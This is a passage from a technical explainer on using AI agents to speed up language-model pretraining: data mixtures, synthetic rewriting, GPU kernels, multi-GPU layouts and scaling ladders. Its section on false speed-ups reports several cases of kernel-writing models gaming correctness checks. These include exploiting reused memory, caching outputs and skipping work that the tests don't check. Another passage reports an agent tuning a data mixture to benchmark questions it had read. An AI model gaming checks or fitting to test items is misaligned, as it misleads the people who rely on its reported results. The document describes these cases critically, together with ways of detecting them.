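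Companies use larger proxies. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Poolside trained about 60 models of around half a billion parameters for each study, on 60 billion tokens. By the 6ND rule, each study took at most 1.1 × 10²² FLOP, or about $21,000. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) avoids training by measuring how many word sequences each source shares with 64 groups of sample text, which takes about 2,000 CPU-hours. All these methods assume that the best mixture for the proxy also suits the full-scale model. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, warns that this assumption inevitably introduces bias.

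Hugging Face had an agent using Claude Opus 5 search for a better data mixture for training a 2-billion-parameter model that reads images and text. The agent had 24 million examples from 185 sources and could filter, repeat, reorder or add data. Each run took 38 hours on eight H100s. The agent tried 19 mixtures, using about 5,800 GPU-hours ($16,000), and raised the average score on ten benchmarks from 58.8% to 62.8%. The best mixture repeated scarce data, placed long answers before short ones, and kept the two thirds of each image source whose text best matched the pictures. These results may not carry over to text-only models.

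The baseline was the best mixture Hugging Face's researchers had found in over 200,000 GPU-hours, but it simply combined all the sources. The agent also started from the data and quality ratings that their work had produced. It ran each mixture only once, but the best one improved all ten scores, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

Fitting the data to the benchmarks may explain more of the result, because Hugging Face reported it on the same ten benchmarks that guided the search. The agent could read the test questions, though it could not train on the test images. After reading 2,114 questions from one benchmark, it concluded that most were about famous people, landmarks, artworks and printed text. It then cut one source of ordinary object-recognition data from 7.9% of the mixture to 0.85%. That change probably helps the score more than it helps users. Testing on benchmarks that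 the agent never sees would show how much of the result depends on this fitting.

The agent also found a bug in the scoring code. The ScienceQA grader accepted "B" but rejected "B" followed by a blank line and an explanation. One mixture had appeared to be 4.6 points worse than the baseline on this test, but after the fix it was 1.6 points better. The agent had already designed two experiments based on the false result.

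### Rewriting text with a language model

Niklaus and colleagues generated over a trillion tokens to find out which kinds of rewriting help. In their standard test, half of the training text was original and half had been rewritten by Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. Turning pages into mathematics problems gave a score of 15.3, tables 14.8, lists of questions and answers 14.5, and tutorials 14.3. Plain summaries scored 13.0, below the 13.8 for DCLM-Baseline alone.

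Increasing the size of the rewriting model beyond 1 billion parameters did not help. With the mathematics prompt, the 270-million-parameter version of Gemma gave a score of 13.8, the 1-billion version 15.3 and the 27-billion version 14.8. Niklaus and colleagues therefore used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to write FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens. This took about 14,700 GPU-hours and cost about $40,000. An earlier dataset of 400 billion tokens, written with a 70-billion-parameter model, took about 352,000 GPU-hours.

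Niklaus and colleagues would have chosen the wrong model if they had relied on inspecting the output. In a sample of 1,000 mathematics problems from each of two models, all of Qwen 3's had complete solutions, compared with 68% of SmolLM2's. Models trained on SmolLM2's text still performed better. The researchers attribute this to variety, since 115 of Qwen's texts opened with the same words, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. An agent can count repeated openings with little compute, but it took training runs to show that variety mattered more than completeness.

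Part of the benefit may come from the rewritten text resembling the tests. The table prompt also calls for a question and answer about each table. It raised the score on SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage, by 18.7 points, which alone adds about 1.6 points to the 12-benchmark average. Scores on two tests of everyday common sense fell. Mixing in original web text recovered some of the loss, and training on rewritten text alone gave lower scores for every format.

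### When good text runs short

Strict filters leave too little text for a large run. Getting 15 trillion tokens from DCLM-Baseline would take about four passes through it, and earlier work cited by Mohri and colleagues found that repetition starts to help less at roughly that point. The shortage is worse in languages other than English. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes a test that kept the best 10% of Arabic web text and had to copy it ten times to fill the run. When text is repeated too many times, the loss on the training text keeps falling while the loss on new text stalls or rises.

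A team can instead loosen its filters. Mohri and colleagues trained models of different sizes on 670 million tokens of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of the same text. Filtering helped small models and short runs, but models with at least 330 million parameters reached a lower loss on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version, given enough passes through the data. The researchers estimate that the same would be true of the whole 240-trillion-token pool at about 10³⁰ FLOP, roughly a thousand times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Filters are therefore worth using, but the right strictness depends on the compute budget. An agent that tunes a filter on short, small runs will tend to make it too strict for the full-scale run.

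Agents make every step from extraction to rewriting cheaper, but they can't give a company the right to use a text. An agent can find a newspaper's archive, read the licence and estimate what the text would add. The newspaper still has to agree to a licence, unless the company's lawyers decide that one isn't necessary.

The supply of human writing is also limited. Mohri and colleagues cite an estimate that the whole internet contains 200 to 500 trillion tokens. A model can rewrite a page to present its facts in a more useful form, but it can't reliably add facts that neither the page nor the model contains. People still have to write the reports of new events and discoveries, and most new text in languages with little writing online.

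## Writing faster GPU kernels and training code

Better data and hyperparameters reduce the compute a model needs to reach a given loss. Faster code lets the same GPUs do the same amount of computation in less time. An agent can test a single kernel in seconds, but to tune the code that runs a model across thousands of GPUs, it needs access to those GPUs.

### Arithmetic and memory traffic

One training step of a large model runs thousands of kernels, for operations such as multiplying two matrices. Each kernel has to fetch its inputs from the GPU's main memory, do the arithmetic and write the results back. The GPU can move data and calculate at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the pace. The roofline model puts this limit in a formula:

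attainable speed = min(peak arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the memory can move per second. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a kernel does for each byte it moves. An H100 can do at most 989 trillion operations and move about 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so a kernel needs to do about 295 operations per byte to keep the arithmetic circuits busy.

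Suppose a kernel has to add or multiply two matrices of 16-bit numbers, each with 4,096 rows and columns. Either way it reads two matrices and writes one:

| Operation | Arithmetic operations | Bytes moved | Arithmetic at peak speed | Memory traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 17 million | 101 million | 0.02 microseconds | 30 microseconds |
| Multiplication | 137 billion | 101 million | 139 microseconds | 30 microseconds |

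The multiplication does 8,192 times as many operations as the addition but takes less than five times as long. The only way to speed up the addition is to move fewer bytes, since faster arithmetic wouldn't help.

The usual way to move fewer bytes is fusion, which combines several operations in one kernel. If the next operation sets every negative entry of the sum to zero, a separate kernel must read the sum and write the result, which takes another 20 microseconds. A fused kernel zeroes those entries before it writes the sum, so the two operations take 30 microseconds instead of 50. FlashAttention, a widely used attention kernel, avoids writing out a table that grows with the square of the text's length. According to *AutoKernel* (2026), this made attention two to four times faster.

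### How an agent works on a kernel

Kernels suit agents because a test takes seconds, a slow but trusted implementation supplies the right answer, and speed is a single number. The work goes like this:

1. Profile a real training step, which means recording how long each kernel takes.
2. Choose a kernel that takes a large share of the time and runs well below its roofline.
3. Write a new version.
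4. Compare its outputs and gradients with those of the trusted implementation, on inputs of many shapes and sizes.
5. Time the old and new versions on the same GPU, many times each.
6. Put the new version into the training code, and check the loss and the time per step.

*AutoKernel* automates most of this with a cycle that keeps or undoes each change, as autoresearch does, and puts each new version through five stages of correctness tests. Finally, it checks the whole model's output and speed.

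The list includes gradients because training needs both a forward and a backward pass for each operation. The forward pass computes the model's outputs, and the backward pass computes the gradients that the optimiser uses to update the parameters. Many benchmarks require a kernel to handle only the forward pass, which is half of what training needs. For example, entrants in TriMul, a well-known contest task, don't have to compute gradients, according to the instructions reproduced in *GPU Forecasters* (2026).

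### From a faster kernel to a faster step

If a kernel takes a share p of each training step and a new version is s times faster, the step takes this fraction of its old time:

new time / old time = (1 − p) + p/s

If a kernel takes 20% of each training step, making it 1.5 times faster reduces the step to 0.8 + 0.133 = 0.933 of its original time, so the team can run about 7% more steps per hour. Even if the kernel took no time at all, the team could run only 25% more.

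The best-known example is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to a program and software keeps those that score well. In 2025 it worked on a matrix multiplication kernel used to train Gemini, Google's main language model. It searched for a better rule for dividing matrices into blocks that suit the chip. This couldn't make the answers wrong because it didn't change the mathematics. Google used half of the matrix shapes it had collected from real use for the search and the other half to test the rule. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the kernel became 23% faster and that Gemini's training time fell by 1%. By the formula, the kernel must have taken about 5% of the training time.

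Even a 1% saving is worth $10 million on a billion-dollar run. The search took days, compared with weeks of expert work. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the payments company Klarna had used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers. The report doesn't describe the starting code, which may have been slow, and gives no newer figure for Gemini.

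Kernel speedups also shrink when measured over the whole process of generating text. In *KernelShift* (2026), an agent's matrix kernels for a Llama model on ordinary processors were 1.62 times faster when timed alone, but the model generated text only 1.07 to 1.10 times faster.

A run's current utilisation limits how much better code can speed it up. A run at 40% utilisation can become at most 2.5 times faster on the same GPUs with the same arithmetic, and the practical limit is lower. *AutoKernel* reports that FlashAttention-3, which experts wrote for the H100, reaches 85% of peak speed. A whole run at that speed would be 2.1 times faster, but it can't get there because GPUs spend time waiting for memory and for each other.

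*RSIBench-Infra* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used hardware specifications to estimate the maximum speed of four post-training jobs. The standard code ran at 36%, 61%, 66% and 68% of the estimated maximum, which leaves room for speed-ups of at most 2.7, 1.6, 1.5 and 1.5 times. No comparable limit is known for gains from better training methods. Newer chips and 8-bit arithmetic raise the maximum speed, but reaching it requires rewriting the kernels.

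### Contest wins and production kernels

Two AI-credited nanoGPT speedrun records came from faster kernels, but agents have done more in contests devoted to kernels. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, built TTT-Discover, which keeps training a language model on its own attempts at a single problem. For TriMul, the open model gpt-oss-120b wrote 512 kernels in each of 50 rounds, mostly building on earlier good ones. Its reward R rose as the runtime fell and was zero if the output was wrong. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward. TTT-Discover needs only one excellent kernel, so it maximises

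log E[e^(βR)]

where E is the average over attempts. The larger β is, the more the best attempts dominate. A run costs about $500.

| GPU | Best human entry (microseconds) | TTT-Discover (microseconds) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,531 | 2,198 | 2.06 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,371 | 1,161 | 1.18 |
| Nvidia B200 | 1,039 | 914 | 1.14 |
| AMD MI300X | 2,516 | 1,556 | 1.62 |

The result depended on the training. When the same model wrote 25,600 kernels without it, the best took 5,390 microseconds on an H100, slower than the fifth-best human entry. The contest's organisers found that the winning kernel followed the same strategy as the best human one but fused more operations. In a second contest, on the attention used by DeepSeek's models, TTT-Discover did not significantly beat the best human entry. *K-Search* (2026) beat the AI record on TriMul a month later, reaching 1,030 microseconds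 on an H100 in its own test after the contest had closed. TriMul comes from models that predict protein structures, so these speedups did not make language model training faster.

By November 2026, the agent system described in *CompoundingKernel* (Dumoulin, 2026) led three leaderboards of SOL-ExecBench, a benchmark for kernels on Nvidia's B200 GPU. The agents had a definition of each of 235 operations but no fast kernel to copy. A controlling language model chose an earlier kernel or a new design and gave each agent one direction to try. On the 209 public problems, their kernels ran 4.40 times faster than the benchmark's reference code. Over a thousand agents worked at once, but Dumoulin found that the rate of reliable measurements limited the search more than the number of agents did. Kernels that share a GPU disturb each other's timing, so even these quick tests need idle GPUs.

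Results against production code are more mixed. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports speeding up workloads at Meta by 1.5 to 2 times and cutting development time from weeks to hours. But *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) tested six coding agents on kernels from a working system for serving models, and none matched the kernel already in use. The best agent reached 10.7% of the roofline. Beating a benchmark's reference code is much easier than beating a kernel that specialists have tuned for years. The strongest contest systems also made far more attempts than these agents did.

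Agents still benefit from human help. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (Shui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that agents in a 2026 contest did better when experts gave them directions and good reference code than when they worked alone. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), people never edited the kernels, but they designed the tests and stepped in when progress stalled, usually to suggest a bolder approach or a reference the agents had missed.

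### How speed-ups turn out to be false

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent system named after Nvidia's language for writing kernels. Import AI's *Cheating reasoning models; better CUDA kernels via AI; life models* (2025) quotes the claim that its kernels ran as much as 10 to 100 times faster than standard ones. An outside user then examined some of the kernels and found them bogus. Sakana admitted, in a correction reproduced in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The company apologised, tightened its tests and promised a revised paper.

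Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a similar trick with reused memory. The kernel does nothing, but the evaluation code reads its output from memory that still holds the reference implementation's correct answer. Other models wrote a real kernel but never called it. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, some kernels stored their output on the first call and returned it on every later one, which made them appear over 1,000 times faster. Clearing the memory and changing the inputs between calls defeats the reused-memory and stored-output tricks.

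A kernel can also skip work that the test doesn't check. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did this with ReLU, the operation that sets negative numbers to zero. All the test inputs were positive, so a kernel that returned them unchanged passed, with a measured speed-up of 374 times. Testing with negative inputs exposes the fault. Comparing the result with the roofline also exposes it, because ReLU has to read and write every number once, and an ordinary version already runs close to the memory's full speed, which leaves little room for a speed-up.

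Numerical tolerance is harder to judge, because even a correct kernel gives slightly different results if it adds numbers in a different order. If the tolerance is too loose, an agent can gain speed by using less precise numbers. TTT-Discover's TriMul kernel stores intermediate results in a 16-bit format. The contest's rules allow this, but the organisers warned that it could make full workloads unstable. That format can't hold numbers above 65,504, so a kernel may pass on small test inputs and fail when a larger value appears in training.

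Timing errors are a more ordinary problem. The CPU sends a kernel to the GPU and continues without waiting for it to finish, so a timer that stops too early measures only the time taken to send it. The test has to wait for the GPU to finish before stopping the timer.

A weak baseline can make a slower kernel look faster. KernelBench, a set of 250 problems, compared new kernels with code in PyTorch, the standard library for building neural networks, but didn't let PyTorch use the H100's fastest circuits for 32-bit matrix multiplication. When Zhang and colleagues enabled those circuits, which takes one line of code, and added hidden inputs, GPT-5.5's average speed-up fell from 1.43 to 0.88 times, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. On problems that combine several operations, the fairer baseline accounted for nearly all of the drop. GPT-5.5 had five separate attempts at each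 problem but couldn't test and revise its code, so agents that can should perform better.

Even a sound comparison may cover too few cases. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) notes that speed-ups measured on a few input shapes shrink in production. Its agent wrote attention kernels to replace those in a working system, and several of the largest gains came from changes outside the kernels. One of these changes removed an unnecessary copy that took about 38 microseconds per call, a gain that a test of the kernel alone would have missed.

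### Splitting a model over many GPUs

A large model doesn't fit on one GPU during training. With a common optimiser, each parameter needs about 16 bytes for its value, its gradient and the optimiser's records, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs 1.1 trillion bytes, which is the memory of 14 H100s. Engineers can split every matrix between GPUs, give each GPU different layers, or give groups of GPUs different text. They can also save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them later. The best combination depends on the model, the GPUs and the network between them.

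At Amazon, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATTUNE*, had an agent search for such combinations. Before each test the agent names the bottleneck and predicts what one change will do to it. It then runs a few training steps and reads the logs. Separate software measures the tokens processed per second per GPU and ignores gains smaller than the noise, usually 3%. These are some of the results on public recipes, averaged over three searches except for Llama 3.1 70B:

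| Model | GPUs | Gain in speed | Utilisation before and after | GPU-hours per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64 H100s | 26% | 36.4%, 46.0% | 133 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 128 B200s | 7% | 22.2%, 23.7% | 394 |
| GLM-4.5 | 128 B200s | 34% | 7.2%, 9.7% | 669 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 64 B200s | 164% | 3.2%, 8.5% | 204 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 128 H100s | 0% | 26.3%, 26.3% | 173 |

The largest gain was on MiniMax-M2, which had the worst starting recipe. That recipe was meant for reinforcement learning on more GPUs and kept the optimiser's state in slow memory outside the GPUs. Recipes already tuned for their hardware improved much less. The agent also sped up nine of Amazon's own post-training jobs by a factor of 1.7 on average, although experts had already tuned them. Results on post-training jobs are indirect evidence about pretraining.

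Agents have a clearer advantage here than in tuning hyperparameters. On MiniMax-M2, the best classical search gained 56%, a third of the agent's gain, and used more than twice as many GPU-hours. Without a filter for memory use, more than half of the classical searches' launches failed. The agent could learn from failed runs and change unlisted settings. Notes from earlier tuning projects also helped it, though Fan and colleagues later found that about a fifth of the lessons in them were wrong. One search followed a wrong lesson and never tried the best layout.

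Each test is expensive, but still cheap compared with a full-scale run. The GLM-4.5 searches averaged about eight launches, each taking roughly 80 GPU-hours and 46 minutes, including the agent's own time. If a launch on 2,048 GPUs also took 46 minutes, it would use about 1,570 GPU-hours, or $4,300 at $2.74 an hour. A 7% gain would save about 290,000 of the 4.4 million GPU-hours in the 70-billion-parameter example. The harder part is getting 2,048 GPUs for an afternoon of tests, most of which won't help.

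A faster layout can also change what the model learns without causing a crash. For example, one setting that appears to affect only communication between GPUs also makes the sums of gradients less precise. Fan and colleagues' software rejects settings known to change training in this way, and compares the loss on the first batch with that of the original setup. In tests, it accepted all 460 sound runs and caught all 29 faulty settings and 5 bugs in the forward pass, but it missed the other 9 bugs. Some of these, such as failing to combine the gradients from different GPUs, affect only the updates, so the first loss looks normal. Fan and colleagues recommend a full training run before anyone relies on a new recipe.

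The broadest test so far is *RSIBench-Infra*, from November 2026, which let agents spend eight hours changing any part of the software on up to 32 processors. In 66% of 130 results, the system became more than 10% faster and passed its quality checks. GPT-6 Astra did this on 16 of 20 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.33 times. Only four tasks involve training, all of them post-training. In one, an agent using Qwen3.8-Max made training 25% faster but scored zero because the result failed the check on losses and gradients.

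### Recovering from faults

On a large cluster, something is always about to break. While training its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100s, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one about every three hours. Training software therefore saves the model's state regularly and restarts from the last copy. Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after a fault. A standard approximation for the best interval is

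interval = √(2 × time to save × average time between faults)

If each save stops training for a minute, the best interval between saves is about 19 minutes. The run then loses about 5% of its time to saving and another 5% to repeated work, plus the time to restart. Reducing the pause to six seconds would lower the combined loss from 10% to about 3%. That gain is as large as the gain from many kernel improvements, and an agent can write the code for it.

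The code is hard to test because a natural fault will almost never occur during a small test. At Meta's rate of faults per GPU, a machine with eight GPUs would fail about once every 264 days. Engineers can disconnect machines or kill programs on purpose, but that only covers the faults they have thought of, and some faults appear only when thousands of GPUs exchange data. After a crash, an agent can read the logs and suggest a cause much faster than a person woken at night. Letting it change a live run is riskier, because stopping 16,384 GPUs for an hour costs about $45,000 at $2.74 per GPU-hour.

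## Testing whether a small-scale gain holds at full scale

A new optimiser, architecture or data filter can help a small model but do nothing for a large one, or even harm it. For example, the data filters that agents wrote for ClimbMix beat random selection at 125 million parameters but not at 1.3 billion. A faster kernel is a more certain gain, because it saves time whatever the model is learning.

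A small-scale gain may disappear at full scale because the change corrects a weakness that only small models have, or because it speeds up early learning, which matters less in a long run. The change may also need a different learning rate at the larger size, so that settings copied from the small run hide its benefit. Or it may cause problems that don't occur in small runs, such as numbers too large for a 16-bit format. Kaplan and colleagues' advice to spend most extra compute on model size came partly from artefacts of small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, recount how later researchers traced the error to choices that mostly distort results in small models, such as how to count parameters and how slowly to raise the learning rate at the start of training.

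Small runs can't rule these problems out. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out that researchers can confirm that a result carries over only by running experiments at a larger scale. An agent can write candidate changes for a few dollars each, but researchers still have to pay for the compute to test the ones that do well in small runs.

### The scaling ladder

Researchers test a change on a series of model sizes, which they call a scaling ladder:

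1. Choose at least three sizes, with the same number of training tokens per parameter.
2. Tune the baseline and the changed version separately at each size, with equal effort.
3. Train both versions and record the final losses.
4. Fit a curve of loss against compute to each version.
5. Extend both curves to the full-scale budget and read off the compute multiplier.
6. Check the prediction on one larger size before adopting the change.

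If model size and data grow together, the scaling law reduces to a curve in compute alone, L = E + A/C^α. Suppose a team fits these two curves, with C in units of 10¹⁹ FLOP (the numbers are invented):

baseline: L = 1.82 + 1.05/C^0.18

with the change: L = 1.82 + 0.99/C^0.175

The change gives a lower loss at the start, but its loss falls slightly more slowly as compute grows, so the compute multiplier shrinks:

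| Compute (FLOP) | Baseline loss | Loss with the change | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 2.870 | 2.810 | 1.39 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.514 | 2.482 | 1.30 |
| 10²¹ | 2.278 | 2.262 | 1.22 |
| 6.3 × 10²⁴ (extrapolated) | 1.915 | 1.916 | 0.96 |

A team that tested the change only at the smallest size would expect it to save 28% of compute, but at 70 billion parameters it would waste about 4%.

The last row is much less certain than the others. If the changed version's loss at 10²¹ FLOP had been 0.002 lower, about the size of seed noise, the fitted curve would predict a gain of 2% or 3% instead of a negative one. The team needs larger runs to settle this, and each step up in scale costs ten times as much as the last. A run at 10²² FLOP costs about $19,000 at $2.74 per GPU-hour, and the team needs at least one for each version.

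Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes such a ladder, with models ranging from 365 million to 35.6 billion active parameters (those a model uses for any one token). The company built it because gains from new designs and datasets often shrink as compute grows.

Microsoft AI calculates the multiplier in training time as well as in FLOP, and the two can differ. One test concerned mixture-of-experts layers, which contain many small networks but send each token to only a few of them. A design with such a layer in every block had a multiplier of 1.03 in FLOP but 0.82 in time, so the company kept its existing design, which alternates these layers with ordinary ones. The company usually compares FLOP, since a new design may be slow only because nobody has written good kernels for it yet.

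### An optimiser's lead that shrinks

The clearest evidence of shrinking gains comes from attempts to replace AdamW, long the standard optimiser for language models. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimisers, several of which had been reported to be twice as fast. They trained models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters on one to eight times the compute-optimal amount of text. For models of up to 520 million parameters, they adjusted each optimiser's settings one at a time until no change helped noticeably.

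Much of the claimed advantage came from poor baselines. Many earlier papers copied AdamW's learning rate from the recipe for GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI. Tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. Using the same settings for both optimisers doesn't make a comparison fair either, because the best values differ. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for another optimiser, Lion.

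No other optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW baseline. Muon and SOAP, which also did well in the speedrun, were about 1.3 times as fast at 130 million parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, Muon averaged 66.98% on ten benchmarks and AdamW 67.15%, so Muon's remaining advantage in loss did not show up in the benchmark average. The fitted curves predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

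*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) also found advantages that disappeared in larger models, but ranked the optimisers differently. Wen and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the two studies' different batch sizes.

The result at 1.2 billion parameters has a weak point. A full search at that size would have taken too much compute to run for every optimiser, so Wen and colleagues predicted the settings from smaller models. They checked the prediction with a full search for AdamW. If Muon's predicted settings were slightly worse, its lead would appear to shrink even if the optimiser was as good as before.

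### Carrying settings from a narrow model to a wide one

Finding the best learning rate by repeating a full-scale run 50 times would take too much compute, so researchers usually tune a small model and adjust its settings for the large one by fixed rules. The best-known set of rules is μP (maximal update parametrisation), which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021.

The rules depend on the model's width, which is how many numbers it uses to represent each token. Each output of a layer is a sum over n inputs, where n is the width:

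h = W₁x₁ + W₂x₂ + … + Wₙxₙ

In one training step, AdamW changes each parameter W by roughly the learning rate η. These changes are correlated with the inputs, so their effects on h mostly add up, and the output shifts by about n × η times the size of a typical input. If the model becomes 16 times wider and the learning rate stays the same, each step shifts the output 16 times as much, and training may become unstable. μP keeps the shift constant by dividing the learning rate of these layers by 16. For example, if a learning rate of 0.008 works best at a width of 256, μP uses 0.0005 at a width of 4,096.

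A model 16 times wider than another of the same depth has about 256 times as many parameters. If its training text grows in proportion to its parameters, training it takes about 65,000 times as much compute. Fifty trial runs on the narrow model would then use less than 0.1% of the compute needed for one run on the wide model.

μP has limits, though. Its theory describes what happens as width grows while the number of training steps stays fixed, but full-scale models also train for more steps. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* cites large tests in which μP set AdamW's learning rate considerably too high, and advises fitting a correction if the width changes by more than a factor of ten. The basic theory also failed for SOAP at realistic widths, until the researchers made the optimiser work on blocks of fixed size. Depth needs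 additional rules. So does weight decay, which worked best when it fell in proportion to width.

With these corrections, the same paper found that Muon, SOAP and a related optimiser, Shampoo, kept their lead over AdamW, staying about 1.4 times as efficient from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When the researchers left the learning rate and weight decay unchanged as the models grew, the advantage quickly vanished. When they scaled Muon's settings by a rule that suits AdamW, its efficiency fell below 1.1 times AdamW's at the largest size. Poor settings could plausibly explain at least part of the decline that Wen and colleagues found. However, the newer estimate does not count the optimisers' own computation, and neither study tested models above 1.4 billion parameters.

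Small errors in settings matter this much because loss changes so little with compute. The same paper estimates that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute.

### What the 2026 studies add

Poor tuning can reverse the apparent trend with size. In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) tested a version of Muon whose weight decay weakens as the learning rate falls. The new version had a compute multiplier of 1.52 with shared settings from a formula developed for Microsoft's models, but 1.03 after separate tuning.

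Xin then repeated the comparison on larger models, from 1.9 million to 15 million active parameters. With shared settings, the gain shrank from 0.035 to 0.024 bits per byte. With tuned settings, it grew from 0.0036 to 0.0051. A researcher who used only shared settings would therefore have overestimated the gain and concluded that it shrinks with scale, when it may grow. The evidence for growth comes from only three model sizes, all tiny, and two of them were run with a single seed. Xin also tried predicting the best settings for the largest model from the two smaller ones. Errors in the predicted settings made results worse by up to 0.002 bits per byte, a large part of the gain being measured.

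An optimiser that needs less text can still take longer to train a model. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in all 20 paired comparisons on equal data, but AdamW did better on language models given equal training time. With the standard Muon code, the optimiser took up over half of the training time. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that Muon kept its lead per step, but not necessarily per hour, in diffusion transformers of 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues cite evidence that efficient code can reduce the overhead to under 10%. An agent that writes kernels could help turn a saving in FLOP into a saving in time.

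Agents could also help with the tuning itself. Lourie and colleagues found that small models are much harder to tune than large ones. In a random search, 7.9% of settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. When they tried 4 combinations of settings per size, no scaling law was visible, and they needed 256 for an accurate one. Small runs take little compute, though, and one run at a billion parameters uses as much as 65,536 runs at 4 million. Setting up and checking hundreds of small runs is tedious for people, but an agent directing a classical search can do it with little human effort.

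Lourie and colleagues used this approach to test whether a transformer's normalisation layers, which keep its internal values at a steady size, should go before or after the main operations. Researchers had taken almost three years to settle on "before". Lourie and colleagues reached the same answer by training about 1,500 models of 4 to 134 million parameters, which together used about as much compute as five runs at a billion parameters.

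The researchers still had to use judgement, because the result depended on how they fitted E, the loss that no model can remove. The extrapolation favoured "after" at very large sizes when each design's curve had its own value for E, but favoured "before" at all sizes when both curves shared one value. They trusted the second result because "before" was also ahead at the sizes they had tested and was easier to tune. They add that their method may not work for changes to the data, since two models trained on different text can have the same loss but different abilities.

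### Gains that appear only at scale

The gains from some of the most important improvements grow with compute. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, the older networks that process text one token at a time. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower loss, which takes larger runs. The gains from most newer refinements to the transformer showed no such growth.

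They then extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets and estimated that, at that scale, moving from LSTMs to transformers was worth a factor of 352, and the better balance of model size and data from Hoffmann and colleagues a further factor of 3.7. All the improvements they counted gave a combined factor of 3,360, and these two made up 88% of that on a logarithmic scale. The exact figures are not very reliable, because the experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters and the extrapolation spans a roughly 100,000-fold increase in compute. The growing gap between LSTMs and transformers is better supported, because it appeared within the experiments.

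An agent that searches with five-minute runs could also miss real gains. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some methods might do worse than the baseline in small models but better in large ones. An agent that discards every change that does worse in a small model would never find these methods. A team could instead keep a few changes whose disadvantage shrinks as models get larger, but it would have to train models at several sizes to see that.

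*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods that suit large budgets because budgets were growing. With fixed budgets, they might have found more methods that work at small scale. If so, agents limited to small experiments have more left to discover than past discoveries suggest.

### Muon's move to the largest models

Muon is the best example of an idea that moved from a small contest to full-scale runs. It started on a 124-million-parameter model in the speedrun and needed changes along the way. Researchers added weight decay and matched the size of Muon's updates to AdamW's, as *Towards a Principled Muon under μP* (2026) describes. Moonshot AI used a further variant to train Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), that run covered 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike,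 and GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 also used Muon.

American developers later adopted Muon too. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a 400-billion-parameter model trained with Muon, again without loss spikes. Microsoft AI used AdamW for MAI-Base-1, the base model from its scaling ladder, but switched to Muon for that model's 2.8-trillion-parameter successor, according to Xin.

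These runs prove that Muon works at full scale, which no ladder of smaller runs could do. They don't measure how much compute it saves at that scale, because that would take a second full-scale run with AdamW.

### The full-scale run

Once the team has frozen the recipe, it can use the ladder to forecast the final loss. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* cites a 67-billion-parameter model whose developers accurately predicted its performance from runs that used a thousandth of the compute. But predicting one recipe's loss is easier than ranking two recipes whose losses differ by a few thousandths.

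The run then takes weeks. The 70-billion-parameter example needs 22 or 23 days on 8,192 H100s. Training MAI-Base-1, which has 34.7 billion active parameters, on 30 trillion tokens took almost the same number of FLOP and used 8,192 newer GPUs. At 20% to 40% utilisation, that run would have taken roughly 10 to 20 days.

Faster coding doesn't shorten this time, because training steps have to run in order, each starting from the parameters that the previous one produced. If the example's model reads 16 million tokens per step, the run takes about 940,000 steps of two seconds each. The team can shorten each step by splitting it over more GPUs, until the added communication time cancels the savings. It can also use larger batches and fewer steps, but beyond a certain batch size, the extra text does little to improve each parameter update.

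An agent can shorten the run only if its code makes each step faster. Suppose that halfway through, it finds a way to complete 7% more steps per hour. The change would save about 18 hours, or $400,000 of GPU time, but a subtle bug could spoil a run that has already cost $6 million. Many teams would wait to use the improvement on the next model.

### Spikes, faults and the decision to stop

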